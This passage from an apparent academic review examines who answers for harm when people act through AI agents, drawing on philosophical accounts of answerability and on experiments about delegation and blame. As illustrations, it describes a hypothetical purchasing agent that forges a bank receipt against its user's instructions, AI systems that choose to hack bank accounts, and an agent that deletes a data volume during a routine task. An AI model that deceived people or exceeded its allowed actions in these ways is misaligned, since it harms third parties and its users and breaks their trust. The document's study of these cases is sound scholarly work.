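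Goetze (2021) explains in *Moral Entanglement* that Enoch uses "taking responsibility" to mean something close to answerability. Someone who takes responsibility comes to owe others a justification if they ask for one, and often an apology and an effort to put things right, but does not admit fault.

Goetze adapts one of Enoch's examples, in which Alex's teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery. Alex didn't encourage her to do it, and he wasn't a bad parent. If he said only that the robbery was not his doing, he would be correct, but most people would feel that he had left something out. On Enoch's account, Alex is not responsible for the robbery at first, but he has a duty to make himself responsible, and once he does, he owes the victims an apology and some help. Goetze thinks this extra step is unnecessary in a case like this. People would object that Alex didn't apologise or help,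 and wouldn't think to complain that he had failed to take on an obligation to do so.

Enoch had anticipated this objection. He imagined a driver who has injured a child and ought to visit the hospital several times. If the driver never visits, he has refused to take responsibility. If he visits once and then stays away, he has taken responsibility but failed to live up to it. Enoch thought only the extra step of taking responsibility could explain the difference. Goetze replies that the driver has done none of what he owed in the first case and some of it in the second.

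If Enoch is right, a principal who refuses to respond breaks a duty but never comes to owe the victim an explanation. On Goetze's view, the principal already owes the explanation and still owes it after refusing. Goetze's view seems closer to what victims complain about.

### Moral entanglement

Goetze calls the connection that creates these obligations moral entanglement, the extent to which a person's identity and agency are tied to what someone or something else does. A woman who emigrated long ago and has few ties to her old country may owe nothing for its wars. A citizen who still lives there but ignores politics may have a duty to take on some obligations, as Enoch describes. A father in Alex's position already has such obligations, and a father who told his daughter to rob someone shares the blame.

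*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies this to computing professionals. They choose a system's training data, decide what to reward and judge when the training is finished, so their intentions still shape its behaviour even when nobody can trace a particular act to them. Their profession also puts them in the best position to foresee harm and to correct the system afterwards. The people who deploy the system are entangled with it too, because where and how they use it determines what it has to respond to.

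Suppose an autonomous drone kills a child. Goetze thinks the engineers, the soldiers who used it and the politicians who authorised it may all be blameless. They still owe the family or community an apology, an account of how it happened and, if possible, compensation. The engineers should also change the system and review how they build such things, or perhaps give up military work.

This is the most useful of these accounts for AI agents, because it covers what developers, deployers and users might each have to do. Its measure of entanglement is less convincing. Goetze holds that the obligation is stronger when the connection is more important to who the person is. That sounds right for parents, but it would mean that an engineer who loves her work owes a victim more than a colleague who built half of the same system just for the salary. Goetze could borrow Enoch's idea that morality sometimes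 requires people to think of themselves in a certain way, so that the colleague ought to see himself as an engineer even if he doesn't. Even then, how much each of them shaped the system seems a better guide to what they owe.

Goetze also acknowledges that such demands can overreach, as when people expected all Muslims to answer for a few extremists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Goetze leaves the ethics of making these demands for another time.

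### Accepting responsibility by choice

When many people are involved with the same system, a victim may not know which of them to turn to. Two proposals would solve this by having someone step forward.

Champagne and Tonkens first made their "blank check" proposal for military robots, and *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023) extends it to all autonomous robots. Under the proposal, a person must publicly vouch for a robot before anyone switches it on. If the robot then does something terrible, that person is to blame and may be punished, even though they neither chose the act nor could have predicted it, and even if nobody had thought of that kind of harm.

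Champagne and Tonkens call this answerability, but they mean much more than a duty to explain. Someone who vouches for a robot becomes blameworthy only if the robot does wrong. They conclude that merely compensating the victim would bypass justice. They want a human being who can suffer for what happened, partly because a person facing punishment would test the robot for longer or decide not to switch it on.

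Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, proposes that people can accept responsibility after the harm as well as before it, but that they can accept only answerability, not blame or punishment. Someone who accepts it must explain the harm to those entitled to ask, and may also have to apologise, find out how the victims are doing and take precautions against a repeat. Kiener's list of obligations is open-ended but doesn't include compensation, and Kiener treats a legal duty to pay as a matter of liability.

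Saying "I'll answer for this" can create an obligation, much as a promise does. The philosopher David Owens argues that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. Someone who receives a promise can insist on it or release the other person from it. Kiener argues that people who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an answer. Being owed one shows them that their injury was more than a misfortune for an insurer to process. They can also decide whether to insist on the answer, which gives them an active part in what happens next.

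Kiener thinks only people involved in developing or using the system can volunteer in this way, and that their offer is worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more they contributed to it. Victims might see a stranger's offer as an insult, or as an attempt to distract them from the people who should be answering for the harm.

Champagne and Tonkens call people who accept responsibility after the harm "martyrs" and think a just community should turn them away, much as it would a celebrity who asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. The comparison is unfair to Kiener, whose volunteer must have had a part in the events and isn't asking for punishment.

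The two proposals may also apply to different machines. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne argues that people have to put pressure on developers before they release a robot, because afterwards the developers can truthfully say they did not cause what it did. But he is referring to robots with something like free will, which he writes nobody has built yet. He doesn't count a robot as truly autonomous if its maker had some input into the particular act. Today's agents use access and carry out tasks that someone gave them, so by this standard they may not need a blank check.

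### Can consent make an innocent person blameworthy?

Kiener's main objection to the blank check is that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to be. Blaming people means finding fault with them. If the person who vouched for a robot was careless, they are already to blame without the agreement, and if they were careful, there is no fault to find. Announcing that you deserve hatred doesn't make you deserve it, and Kiener thinks blame works the same way. He makes the same argument about punishment. Criminal law does allow some convictions without proof of fault, but usually for lesser offences that carry little stigma, so it is a poor model for cases like a robot massacring prisoners.

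Champagne and Tonkens reply that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", especially when there is no other kind of fault. If nobody may switch on a robot until someone vouches for it, the harm would not have happened without that person's decision to vouch. The person also knew that an autonomous machine might do harm, even if they couldn't know what harm.

This does not answer the objection. The child would also have lived if Williams's driver had stayed at home, and he knew that driving was dangerous, but he is still blameless. If releasing the robot was reasonable, vouching for the robot did not make releasing it less reasonable.

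Consent can create a duty to pay, though. Champagne and Tonkens give the everyday example of parents who vouch for a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, a parent who guaranteed the loan owes the bank money, but nobody concludes that the parent has done something wrong. Similarly, a principal who promised to compensate anyone their agent harmed would owe the compensation, however little control they had. So the blank check would work better as a promise to pay, although Champagne and Tonkens like that version least.

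Kiener's own proposal avoids the objection, because a blameless person can owe an explanation. The apology is more awkward, because Kiener says a real apology must acknowledge responsibility. The volunteer therefore has to apologise as the person who answers for the harm, without confessing to a wrong. Some victims will probably find this evasive.

### Paid scapegoats and missing volunteers

A firm could satisfy either proposal by paying somebody to take the blame or give the explanations. Champagne and Tonkens originally described the blank check as an exchange in which the holder of an office gives up some freedom for social prestige. That exchange sounds reasonable for a general, but much worse for a junior employee whose contract says she vouches for the company's agents.

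Champagne and Tonkens distinguish their volunteer from a scapegoat, whom other people pick after the harm without asking. They also reject "framing", in which others pick someone beforehand. But the junior employee agreed in advance and in writing, and Champagne and Tonkens explicitly say that a job may come with answerability for a robot. They concede that powerful people tend to escape punishment under any system, and claim only that the blank check would at least identify the right target. But it can't identify the right target if a powerful person can hire someone else to take the blame.

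Kiener's requirement of involvement rules out a hired stranger, but not the employee who pressed the button. She may be closer to the harm than anyone, even though her managers made all the important decisions. Both proposals would be better if they required the volunteer to have had the authority to keep the agent switched off. The volunteer could then explain why the firm used the agent, and the threat of consequences would fall on someone able to act on it.

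People who don't want to volunteer are a bigger problem, since a principal who says "it was out of my control" is unlikely to step forward. Champagne and Tonkens raise this objection to schemes that seek a volunteer after the harm has happened, because if nobody comes forward, no one answers for it. Under their own rule, a robot without a volunteer stays off. They accept that this might keep useful machines in storage, but think less autonomous ones could do most of the same work.

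Kiener admits that a voluntary scheme may only narrow the gap. He thinks people are sometimes obliged to accept answerability, at least when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully answer for it. Refusing in such cases would humiliate the victims. He also suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs, which he thinks is fair because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment.

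Both of these remedies make the scheme less voluntary. Kiener raised this problem for the military version of the blank check. If commanders can freely decline, no one will answer for some harms, but if they can't, their consent does little to justify what happens to them later. His own job requirement has the same problem, though it matters less because the burden is smaller. For ordinary software, vouching might also become a box that everyone ticks. Champagne and Tonkens say that a person alone in a basement can't vouch for a robot, any more than they could marry without a witness, but they don't say who would act as witness for millions of users.

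### A purchasing agent that cheats

Leah wants a second-hand cello for her daughter. She gives a purchasing agent a limit of £900, allows it to pay only through her bank and tells it to deal honestly. It has bought things for her for months without trouble, and she reads its records every week. The agent finds a cello that a stranger called Marek is selling for £900. When the payment fails, the agent sends him a forged bank receipt, and he posts the cello. Two weeks later he writes to tell Leah that he lost a £300 deposit on a flat because the money never came.

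Leah has to pay for the cello or send it back, because she can't keep something she hasn't paid for. The philosophers disagree about what else she owes.

| View | What Leah owes Marek besides the cello or its price |
|---|---|
| Williams | No definite debt, though she should feel some agent-regret and will probably want to help |
| Wolf | A virtuous person would apologise and offer some help, but Marek can't demand the £300 |
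| Enoch | If the fraud falls within the penumbra of her agency, she may have a duty to take responsibility. She would then owe an explanation, an apology and some effort to put things right |
| Goetze | If she is entangled enough, she owes these things already. The agent's developers owe them more clearly |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Blame and perhaps punishment, if she vouched for the agent beforehand. If she didn't, blaming her now would make her a scapegoat |
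| Kiener | An explanation, and perhaps an apology and precautions, if she accepts answerability. She probably doesn't have to accept it, since the loss is modest and the developer could answer instead |

There is a strong case that Leah owes Marek an explanation, even though she would probably be excused under Kiener's test. She can read the agent's records and Marek can't. He needs to know whether he dealt with a thief and whether the same thing could happen to the next seller, and she could tell him in an evening. If she replied only that the agent had acted on its own, she would be right that she wasn't to blame, but she would be withholding information he badly needs.

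Marek can ask for this without accusing her. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues for responding to people who cause accidental harm in ways that don't blame them, and draws on restorative justice, among other practices. In restorative justice, the people involved in a harm meet to discuss what happened and what might repair it. Such a conversation would suit Leah and Marek better than a public confession.

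Whether Leah owes Marek the £300 is harder to decide. It would be decent of her to offer some of it, and she would owe all of it if she had promised to cover her agent's mistakes. Without such a promise, the developer seems a better candidate to pay, since it built an agent that forged a receipt when a payment failed. A court might make either of them pay without finding any fault. If Marek had lost his life savings, the case for Leah answering him would be much stronger, but it wouldn't follow that she had to replace them. Explaining what happened takes her about as much effort whether he lost £300 or £300,000, while a duty to repair the whole loss could ruin someone who had done nothing wrong.

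## Does acting through an agent lower the responsibility people feel and assign?

Philosophers can work out what Leah owes Marek without asking whether she feels responsible for the forged receipt. Psychologists have studied that feeling, and the responsibility onlookers assign to someone who acts through another person or a machine. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, a person's responsibility falls as an AI system does more of the work, while in others, people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with a colleague.

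### The feeling of having done something

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. People normally have it when they flip a switch and see the light come on, but they don't have it when someone else pushes their finger against the switch. This feeling differs from feeling responsible. For example, a father may feel responsible for a window his son broke without feeling at all that he threw the ball.

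The simplest way to measure these feelings is to ask people how responsible they felt, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. But most people know which answer makes them look decent, so psychologists also ask participants to press a key, listen for a tone a fraction of a second later and estimate the gap. People judge the gap to be shorter when they moved voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding, and they take a longer estimate of the same gap as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

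Participants' time estimates are hard to fake, because few people could guess how many milliseconds a responsible person would report, but it is less clear what the estimates measure. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, call the method widely used but debated. They found that binding weakened as people learned when to act in a timing task, at least under some kinds of feedback, although one might expect people to feel more in control as they improve.

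### Giving orders to another person

When one person orders another to do harm, responsibility might shift to the person who gave the order, or neither might feel responsible. To find out which, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had women in groups of three take turns as commander, executor and victim in a laboratory. The executor sat opposite the victim and pressed one of two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock on the hand and the other did not. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after either key press. In some rounds, the executor chose the key and earned five cents for each shock, while the commander only watched. In others, the commander told her which key to press, and both earned the five cents.

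Executors rated themselves 89% responsible when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders. Their estimates of the gap also rose from 437 to 487 milliseconds, which suggests that their sense of agency weakened. Commanders rated themselves 81.5% responsible for the shocks they ordered, but they estimated the gap at 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By the timing measure, they felt no more agency when giving orders than when watching.

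Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders said they felt responsible because they knew they should. A simpler explanation for the timing result is that the commander hadn't pressed the key, so in a second experiment she gave her order by pressing a key of her own and estimated the time from that press to the tone. Her estimates still didn't depend on whether the executor had to obey. But even if commanders lacked the feeling of authorship, their ratings may have been sincere. Like the father with the broken window, a commander can believe she is responsible for something she didn't do herself, and that belief probably matters more than the feeling to whether she will answer for it.

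The second experiment also more closely resembled using an autonomous agent. Commanders rated themselves 90% responsible when the executor had to obey. The rating fell to 64% when a computer scrambled the orders, so that the executor was equally likely to receive the opposite order. It was 42% when the executor received the right order but was free to ignore it. People apparently feel less responsible when whoever carries out their instructions has a choice. Money may explain some of the drop, though, because commanders earned nothing from the shocks that a free executor gave. The executor was also another person, who could take the blame.

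It is unclear whether giving orders made anyone crueller. In the first experiment, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free executors (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.3 against 36.3).

### Giving orders to a machine

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), the same participants gave orders to a human, gave orders to a robot, and passed the experimenter's orders on to a human. The robot was a simple device that pressed whichever button the participant had picked.

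In a study with 48 people, participants rated themselves 86% responsible when they commanded a robot, 76% when they commanded a human and 56% when they were intermediaries. In a companion study in a brain scanner, ratings were similarly lower for intermediaries but did not clearly differ between commanding a robot (82%) and commanding a human (81%). So commanding a robot instead of a human did not lower felt responsibility in either study, and may have raised it in one.

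Caspar and colleagues explain the higher rating by saying that people can shift responsibility onto another person, but not onto a device without intentions. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity fit this explanation, since participants reacted more strongly to the victim's pain when a robot had pressed the button. However, they ordered about as many shocks through a robot as through a human, between 22 and 23 out of 60 on average. People who felt more responsible tended to order fewer, but this correlation doesn't show that the feeling held them back. A dislike of giving shocks may have led them both to order fewer and to feel more responsible.

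How much of this applies to AI agents depends on what lowered responsibility in the human cases. One cause was following someone else's orders. An employee whose manager tells her to run an agent is in that position, and will probably feel less responsible than the manager, whatever kind of agent it is. Another cause seems to have been the executor's freedom to do something else. The 2022 robot had no such freedom, because it always obeyed. An AI agent that picks its own steps is also a machine, but its principal can't count on it to follow instructions exactly, which makes it more like the 2018 executor, who was free to act differently.

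Some evidence suggests that people respond to an AI agent more as they would to the free executor. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) reports from earlier research that people tend to feel less agency when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even if they have as much control as before. The timing results are a poor guide here because they may not apply to machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found a link between timing and sense of agency when two people moved together but not when a person moved with a computer.

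### Judging one's own wrongs

People generally judge themselves more kindly than they judge others, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. An AI system could make this easier by giving a person something else to blame. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this idea in three preregistered studies, publishing their plans before collecting data. Their 1,259 participants read short written scenarios and judged the people in them.

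In one vignette, the owner of a self-driving Tesla chose its "Assertive" driving style and the car hit a pedestrian. Half the participants imagined being the owner, and the other half read about an owner called Alex. On a scale from −50 (very bad, deserving a lot of blame) to 50, the first group rated themselves −32.6 and the second rated Alex −36.0. The first group also rated the car's mental abilities, such as how well it could sense what was happening around it, slightly higher (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7). Dong and Bocian treat this rating as a proxy for responsibility, but people can believe that a car notices a lot without blaming it.

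Dong and Bocian's next study is better evidence. Someone with ten dollars to divide with a stranger consults Delphi, a real AI system that gave short verdicts on moral questions, and then keeps eight dollars. Delphi's verdict on this split switched between ethical and unethical with trivial changes to the question, such as a capital letter, so they could use both answers.

| Delphi's verdict on keeping eight dollars | Judgement of oneself | Judgement of someone else |
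|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged their own selfish choice less harshly than another person's only when Delphi had approved of it, and more harshly when Delphi had disapproved. More surprisingly, Delphi's approval made another person's selfishness look worse (right-hand column), perhaps because participants thought the other person was using the machine as an excuse, as they seemed to be doing themselves.

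A third study compared judgements of a man and a woman who kept the eight dollars. Participants were kinder to the person of their own gender when Delphi had approved (−0.5 against −7.6), but not when Delphi played no part (−9.9 against −8.6). (The paper seems to print the statistical tests for these two comparisons the wrong way round.)

These studies show that people use an AI system's approval as an excuse for themselves more readily than for others. They don't show that an AI's approval has a different effect from a person's, because Dong and Bocian did not compare Delphi with a human adviser. A friend who said that keeping eight dollars was fine might have provided just as good an excuse.

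### What observers do as the AI does more

Onlookers have less reason to be lenient. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults a vignette about a legal recommendation that was inappropriate because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched for and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence. In another, the AI drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

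| AI's involvement | Responsibility of the human reviewer (1–7) | Responsibility of the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| High | 3.87 | 4.76 |

From the first version to the last, the reviewer's responsibility fell by 1.69 points, while the AI's rose by 2.77. Participants therefore assigned more responsibility in total when the AI did most of the work.

Liu and Li warn that the versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could step in, so the drop can't be attributed to the AI alone. A reviewer who is only allowed to check procedure is responsible for less, and participants might have given the same answers if a senior colleague had done the analysis. Participants also reported that the reviewer had less control in the later versions, but they had just read this in the vignettes. Liu and Li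 did not retain 18 of the 318 people they first recruited, and their surviving records don't show why, or whether those people had already read a vignette. They also have no record of a preregistration.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026), Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's freedom more directly. In their scenario, an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants from the UK and the US rated how far each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They scored each party separately out of 100, so they could blame everyone or nobody.

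| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| A person told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told a person to make money, and the person chose to hack | 94 | About 25 |

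The user's blame fell most when the AI, rather than the user, chose the illegal method. This roughly fits the control and knowledge conditions, because a person who asks for money hasn't asked for a crime. But the user still received about 50 points of blame out of 100, and almost as many when the AI had also picked its own goal, although the user then had even less to do with the harm. Observers seem to reduce, but not eliminate, the blame they assign to people who say an agent acted on its own.

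The bottom two rows reverse the roles. A human who follows an AI's order to hack gets far more blame (87) than an AI that follows a human's order (47). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less able to refuse. This helps explain why a principal can't easily shift blame onto an obedient agent, while a manager may shift it more easily onto an employee.

Further experiments added more parties to the story. In one version, the AI's developer had skipped safety tests that might have predicted the hacking. Participants thought the developer had caused the loss about as much as the AI had. Their view of the AI hardly changed, but they held the user less responsible, even though the user had also left the AI unsupervised. Users may therefore reduce their own blame more by pointing to the developer than to the AI.

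In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same harmless instruction as before, but blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. Part of this large drop may be due to differences between the volunteers, because each version was shown to a separate group and the later group was about eight years older on average. All these experiments also used the same bank-hacking story. If the effect is real, an account of an incident that lists every component will make the user look less guilty than one that just mentions "the AI".

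### When working with an AI raises responsibility

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, used stories about a two-member bank team that made a mistake while processing loan applications. In some studies the team had discriminated against applicants, and in others it had lent people more than they could repay. One version of each story paired a human with an AI system, and the other paired the human with a colleague. The stories didn't indicate which team member was at fault.

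Participants moved a slider to divide responsibility, with 100 assigning all of it to the human. In half the comparisons, that human was the participant. The table also gives each effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Whose responsibility | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | *d* |
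|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | An employee's | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The participant's | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | The participant's | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Someone called Jo's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The effect appeared every time. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that it is strong enough to overcome self-serving bias, since people took more responsibility when the alternative was leaving it with an AI. But the bias persisted in the fourth study, where participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave Jo, by about 8 points when working with an AI and about 10 when working with a colleague. Dong and Bocian lacked this comparison between AI and human teammates. People went easier on themselves in both kinds of team, and no more so with an AI than with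 a human colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as confined by its instructions and its role at work, so they assume the human was the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second study, participants rated the human as having much more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague. Those ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average effect of about 12, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified how they had divided it.

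Whether people saw a mind in the AI, meaning abilities such as planning or telling right from wrong, did not explain the effect. By contrast, Joo (2024) found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more when they perceive a human-like mind in it. The findings are compatible, because a bank employee might think an AI is clever and still assume it has no authority over a loan.

The slider makes the results harder to interpret because it forces participants to give the human whatever responsibility they don't give the AI. Someone who thinks it is silly to hold software responsible must push the slider towards the human, even if they don't think the human did anything wrong. We can't tell from the answers whether participants felt more responsible or just believed that a machine can't be responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their studies, and they acknowledge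 that imagined mistakes at one kind of bank may not represent other work. They suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority to act, as many autonomous agents do.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while Liu and Li compared an AI that did a little with an AI that did a lot. An accountant who signs off an AI's figures might well get more blame than one who signs off a colleague's figures, and less than one who did the sums herself. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared an AI car warning system with a purely mechanical one. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the AI system, but not between the driver and the mechanical one, although they regarded both systems as mere tools. People therefore seem to assign more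 responsibility to an AI than to a simple device, and less than to a person.

The stories also differ in how much they reveal about who did what. The bank's audit blamed a team but did not identify which member had made the mistake, and participants leaned towards blaming the human. In Carro and Lagnado's story the AI plainly chose to hack, and participants leaned towards blaming the AI. The PocketOS deletion resembles the second story, because Crane gave the agent a routine task and the agent chose to delete the volume. Observers might blame him less for that reason, although, unlike Carro and Lagnado's user, he had left a powerful token within the agent's reach. A loan officer whose AI adviser contributed to a bad decision in some unknown way is in a weaker position, and may be blamed for a mistake that was mostly the software's.

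Neither kind of story suggests that people stop holding any human responsible when an AI agent acts. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm that AI systems caused on their watch. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can reply that those people were being unfair. But the public probably won't accept "the agent did it" as a complete answer from a principal.

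It is harder to say how much responsibility principals will accept themselves, because in most of these experiments the mistake was imaginary and admitting it had no real consequences. A participant who rates his responsibility for a discriminatory loan at 56 out of 100 loses nothing and may enjoy feeling honest. A loan officer who admits the same to her employer could lose her job, and a founder who admits it to his customers could face a claim for damages. Dong and Bocian expect self-serving bias to grow when people have something real at stake. That seems likely, although their evidence also comes from vignettes.

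The shock experiments involved real pain and real money, but the sums were only a few euros and the victims had agreed to take part. Commanders did not have to explain themselves to anyone who had suffered an unexpected loss, such as a vanished booking. A commander's responsibility rating of 80 or 90% is also weak evidence of whether she would have apologised or paid, since people can feel responsible and still refuse to answer for what happened. Experiments in which people choose whether to delegate, knowing that someone may punish them for the result, are closer to the decision a principal faces.

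## Do people hand tasks to agents to avoid blame, and does it work?

A principal may use an agent partly to be less closely associated with the outcome. Some businesses openly offer this as a service. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) quote a consultancy that supplied temporary executives to troubled companies. The consultancy advertised that a temporary executive could make the unpopular decisions and move on, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

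A principal like this wants to escape other people's anger. Another principal may want to avoid thinking badly of himself, and an agent could help with that even if nobody else found out. Some experiments test the first motive by letting other people punish the principal. In others nobody can punish him, so he has only his own judgment of himself to avoid.

### Paying someone else to be selfish

Economists usually study selfishness with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide money with another player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing, but many give something. In Bartling and Fischbacher's version, dictators had to choose between a fair and an unfair split, and 35% chose the fair one even though nobody could punish them.

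*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which some principals repeatedly decided how much to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to pick the agents who gave least, so they never had to ask anyone to be selfish. The agents could feel that they were only doing what their principals wanted.

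Bartling and Fischbacher added the threat of a fine, which that game lacked. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, and each group shared 20 points worth about $2.40 each. The first student could split the points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for the first and second students and one each for the other two. The first student could also hand the choice to the second, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the two students who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

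| How the unfair split came about | Points lost by the first student | Points lost by the second student |
|---|---|---|
| The first student chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first student delegated, and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first student let a die decide | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The first student could only be fair or delegate, and delegated; the second chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to another person spared the first student more than two-thirds of the punishment. The last row is the most striking. It comes from a version in which first students couldn't choose the unfair split themselves, so anyone who delegated had turned down a guaranteed fair split, probably hoping the second student would choose the unfair one. The recipients still punished mainly the second student.

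Students seem to have expected delegating to protect them from punishment. Only 6 out of 35 delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 20 out of 36 when recipients could. Delegating worked, earning them an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being openly unfair. In another version, where students played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and recipients never learned to punish it more.

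However, delegation didn't make the recipients worse off overall. When punishment was possible, about 60% of groups got the fair split whether or not the first student could delegate, because most second students chose fairly when they could lose money for being unfair. When nobody could punish them, five of the six who received the decision chose the unfair split. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so a principal who delegates to one may avoid some blame without passing on the fear of punishment that kept these students fair.

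### Measuring a delegator's share

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a formula that divides responsibility among the players according to how much each player's move raised the apparent probability of the bad outcome.

In the version where the first student could only be fair or delegate, an observer might expect half of the first students to delegate and 40% of the second students to be unfair if given the choice. Before either student chooses, the chance of an unfair split is half of 40%, or 20%. Delegating raises it to 40%, and the second student raises it to 100% by choosing the unfair split. The first student has added 20 of the 80 percentage points, so they bear a quarter of the responsibility and the second student bears the rest.

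In the main version, the formula gives the delegator only about 2%, because most observers expected second students to behave much like first students, so handing over the choice barely changed the odds. The formula explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for the unfairness of the outcome and 29% for the unkindness of each player's intentions. But recipients were harder on delegators than the formula predicted. About a quarter of the points they took from the two students came from the delegator.

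The formula also assigns no responsibility to chance, on the assumption that only people can be responsible. If delegating to a die makes the unfair split more likely and the die then picks it, the student who delegated bears all the responsibility. How the formula would treat an AI agent depends on whether the agent counts as a player or as a complicated die. Even with a real die, recipients were more lenient than the formula implies, taking about a third less from students who rolled it than from those who chose the unfair split themselves.

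Handing a decision to a powerless intermediary can still deflect some blame. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that recipients punished dictators less for being selfish through an intermediary, even though the intermediary could only choose between two unfair outcomes. Recipients also punished the intermediary more in this case than when the dictator chose one of those outcomes directly. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only trigger a random draw.

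Sending someone else to deliver bad news may increase the blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision-maker kept the decision but could have a spokesperson announce it. When there was room to shift the blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if an unfair decision came from the spokesperson. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. A go-between apparently reduces blame for the principal only if the go-between seems to make some part of the decision.

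### Asking a machine for profit

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, removed the angry recipient and the human go-between. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, with no punishment for lying. The rolls added up to 35, but reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents.

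In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report them.

| How participants reported the rolls | What a cheat had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter a false number | 95% |
| With explicit rules | Tell the program which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
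| With training examples | Choose a set of examples in which the reports were higher than the rolls | About 50% |
| With a general goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" and towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned participants to the four methods, so the differences can't be due to dishonest participants choosing the dial. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same.

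With explicit rules, a participant who wanted more money had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, the participant only asked for more profit. The program calculated a target total from the dial's setting and changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to it. The participant collected the money without naming a false number, and could think of the lie as the program's.

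Vague goals have had similar results outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms, set to maximise profit, that encouraged drivers to move around to create artificial price surges. A manager at such a firm may not know how the software will raise profits. Participants in the experiment could know, because the only way to earn more from a die roll was to misreport it. When Köbis and colleagues showed the sets of training examples to a separate group, most people correctly predicted what a program trained on each would do. So although the dial made cheating more comfortable, a participant who turned it towards profit was, by the knowledge condition, about as much to blame as one who wrote the rule.

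The drop in honesty from 95% to 15% probably exaggerates how many people set out to lie. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. A participant who moved the dial by one notch, perhaps thinking that a little profit sounded reasonable, counted as a partial cheat. The dial did increase cheating, however. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the die rolls reported, which separates small lies from large ones, and their main findings held.

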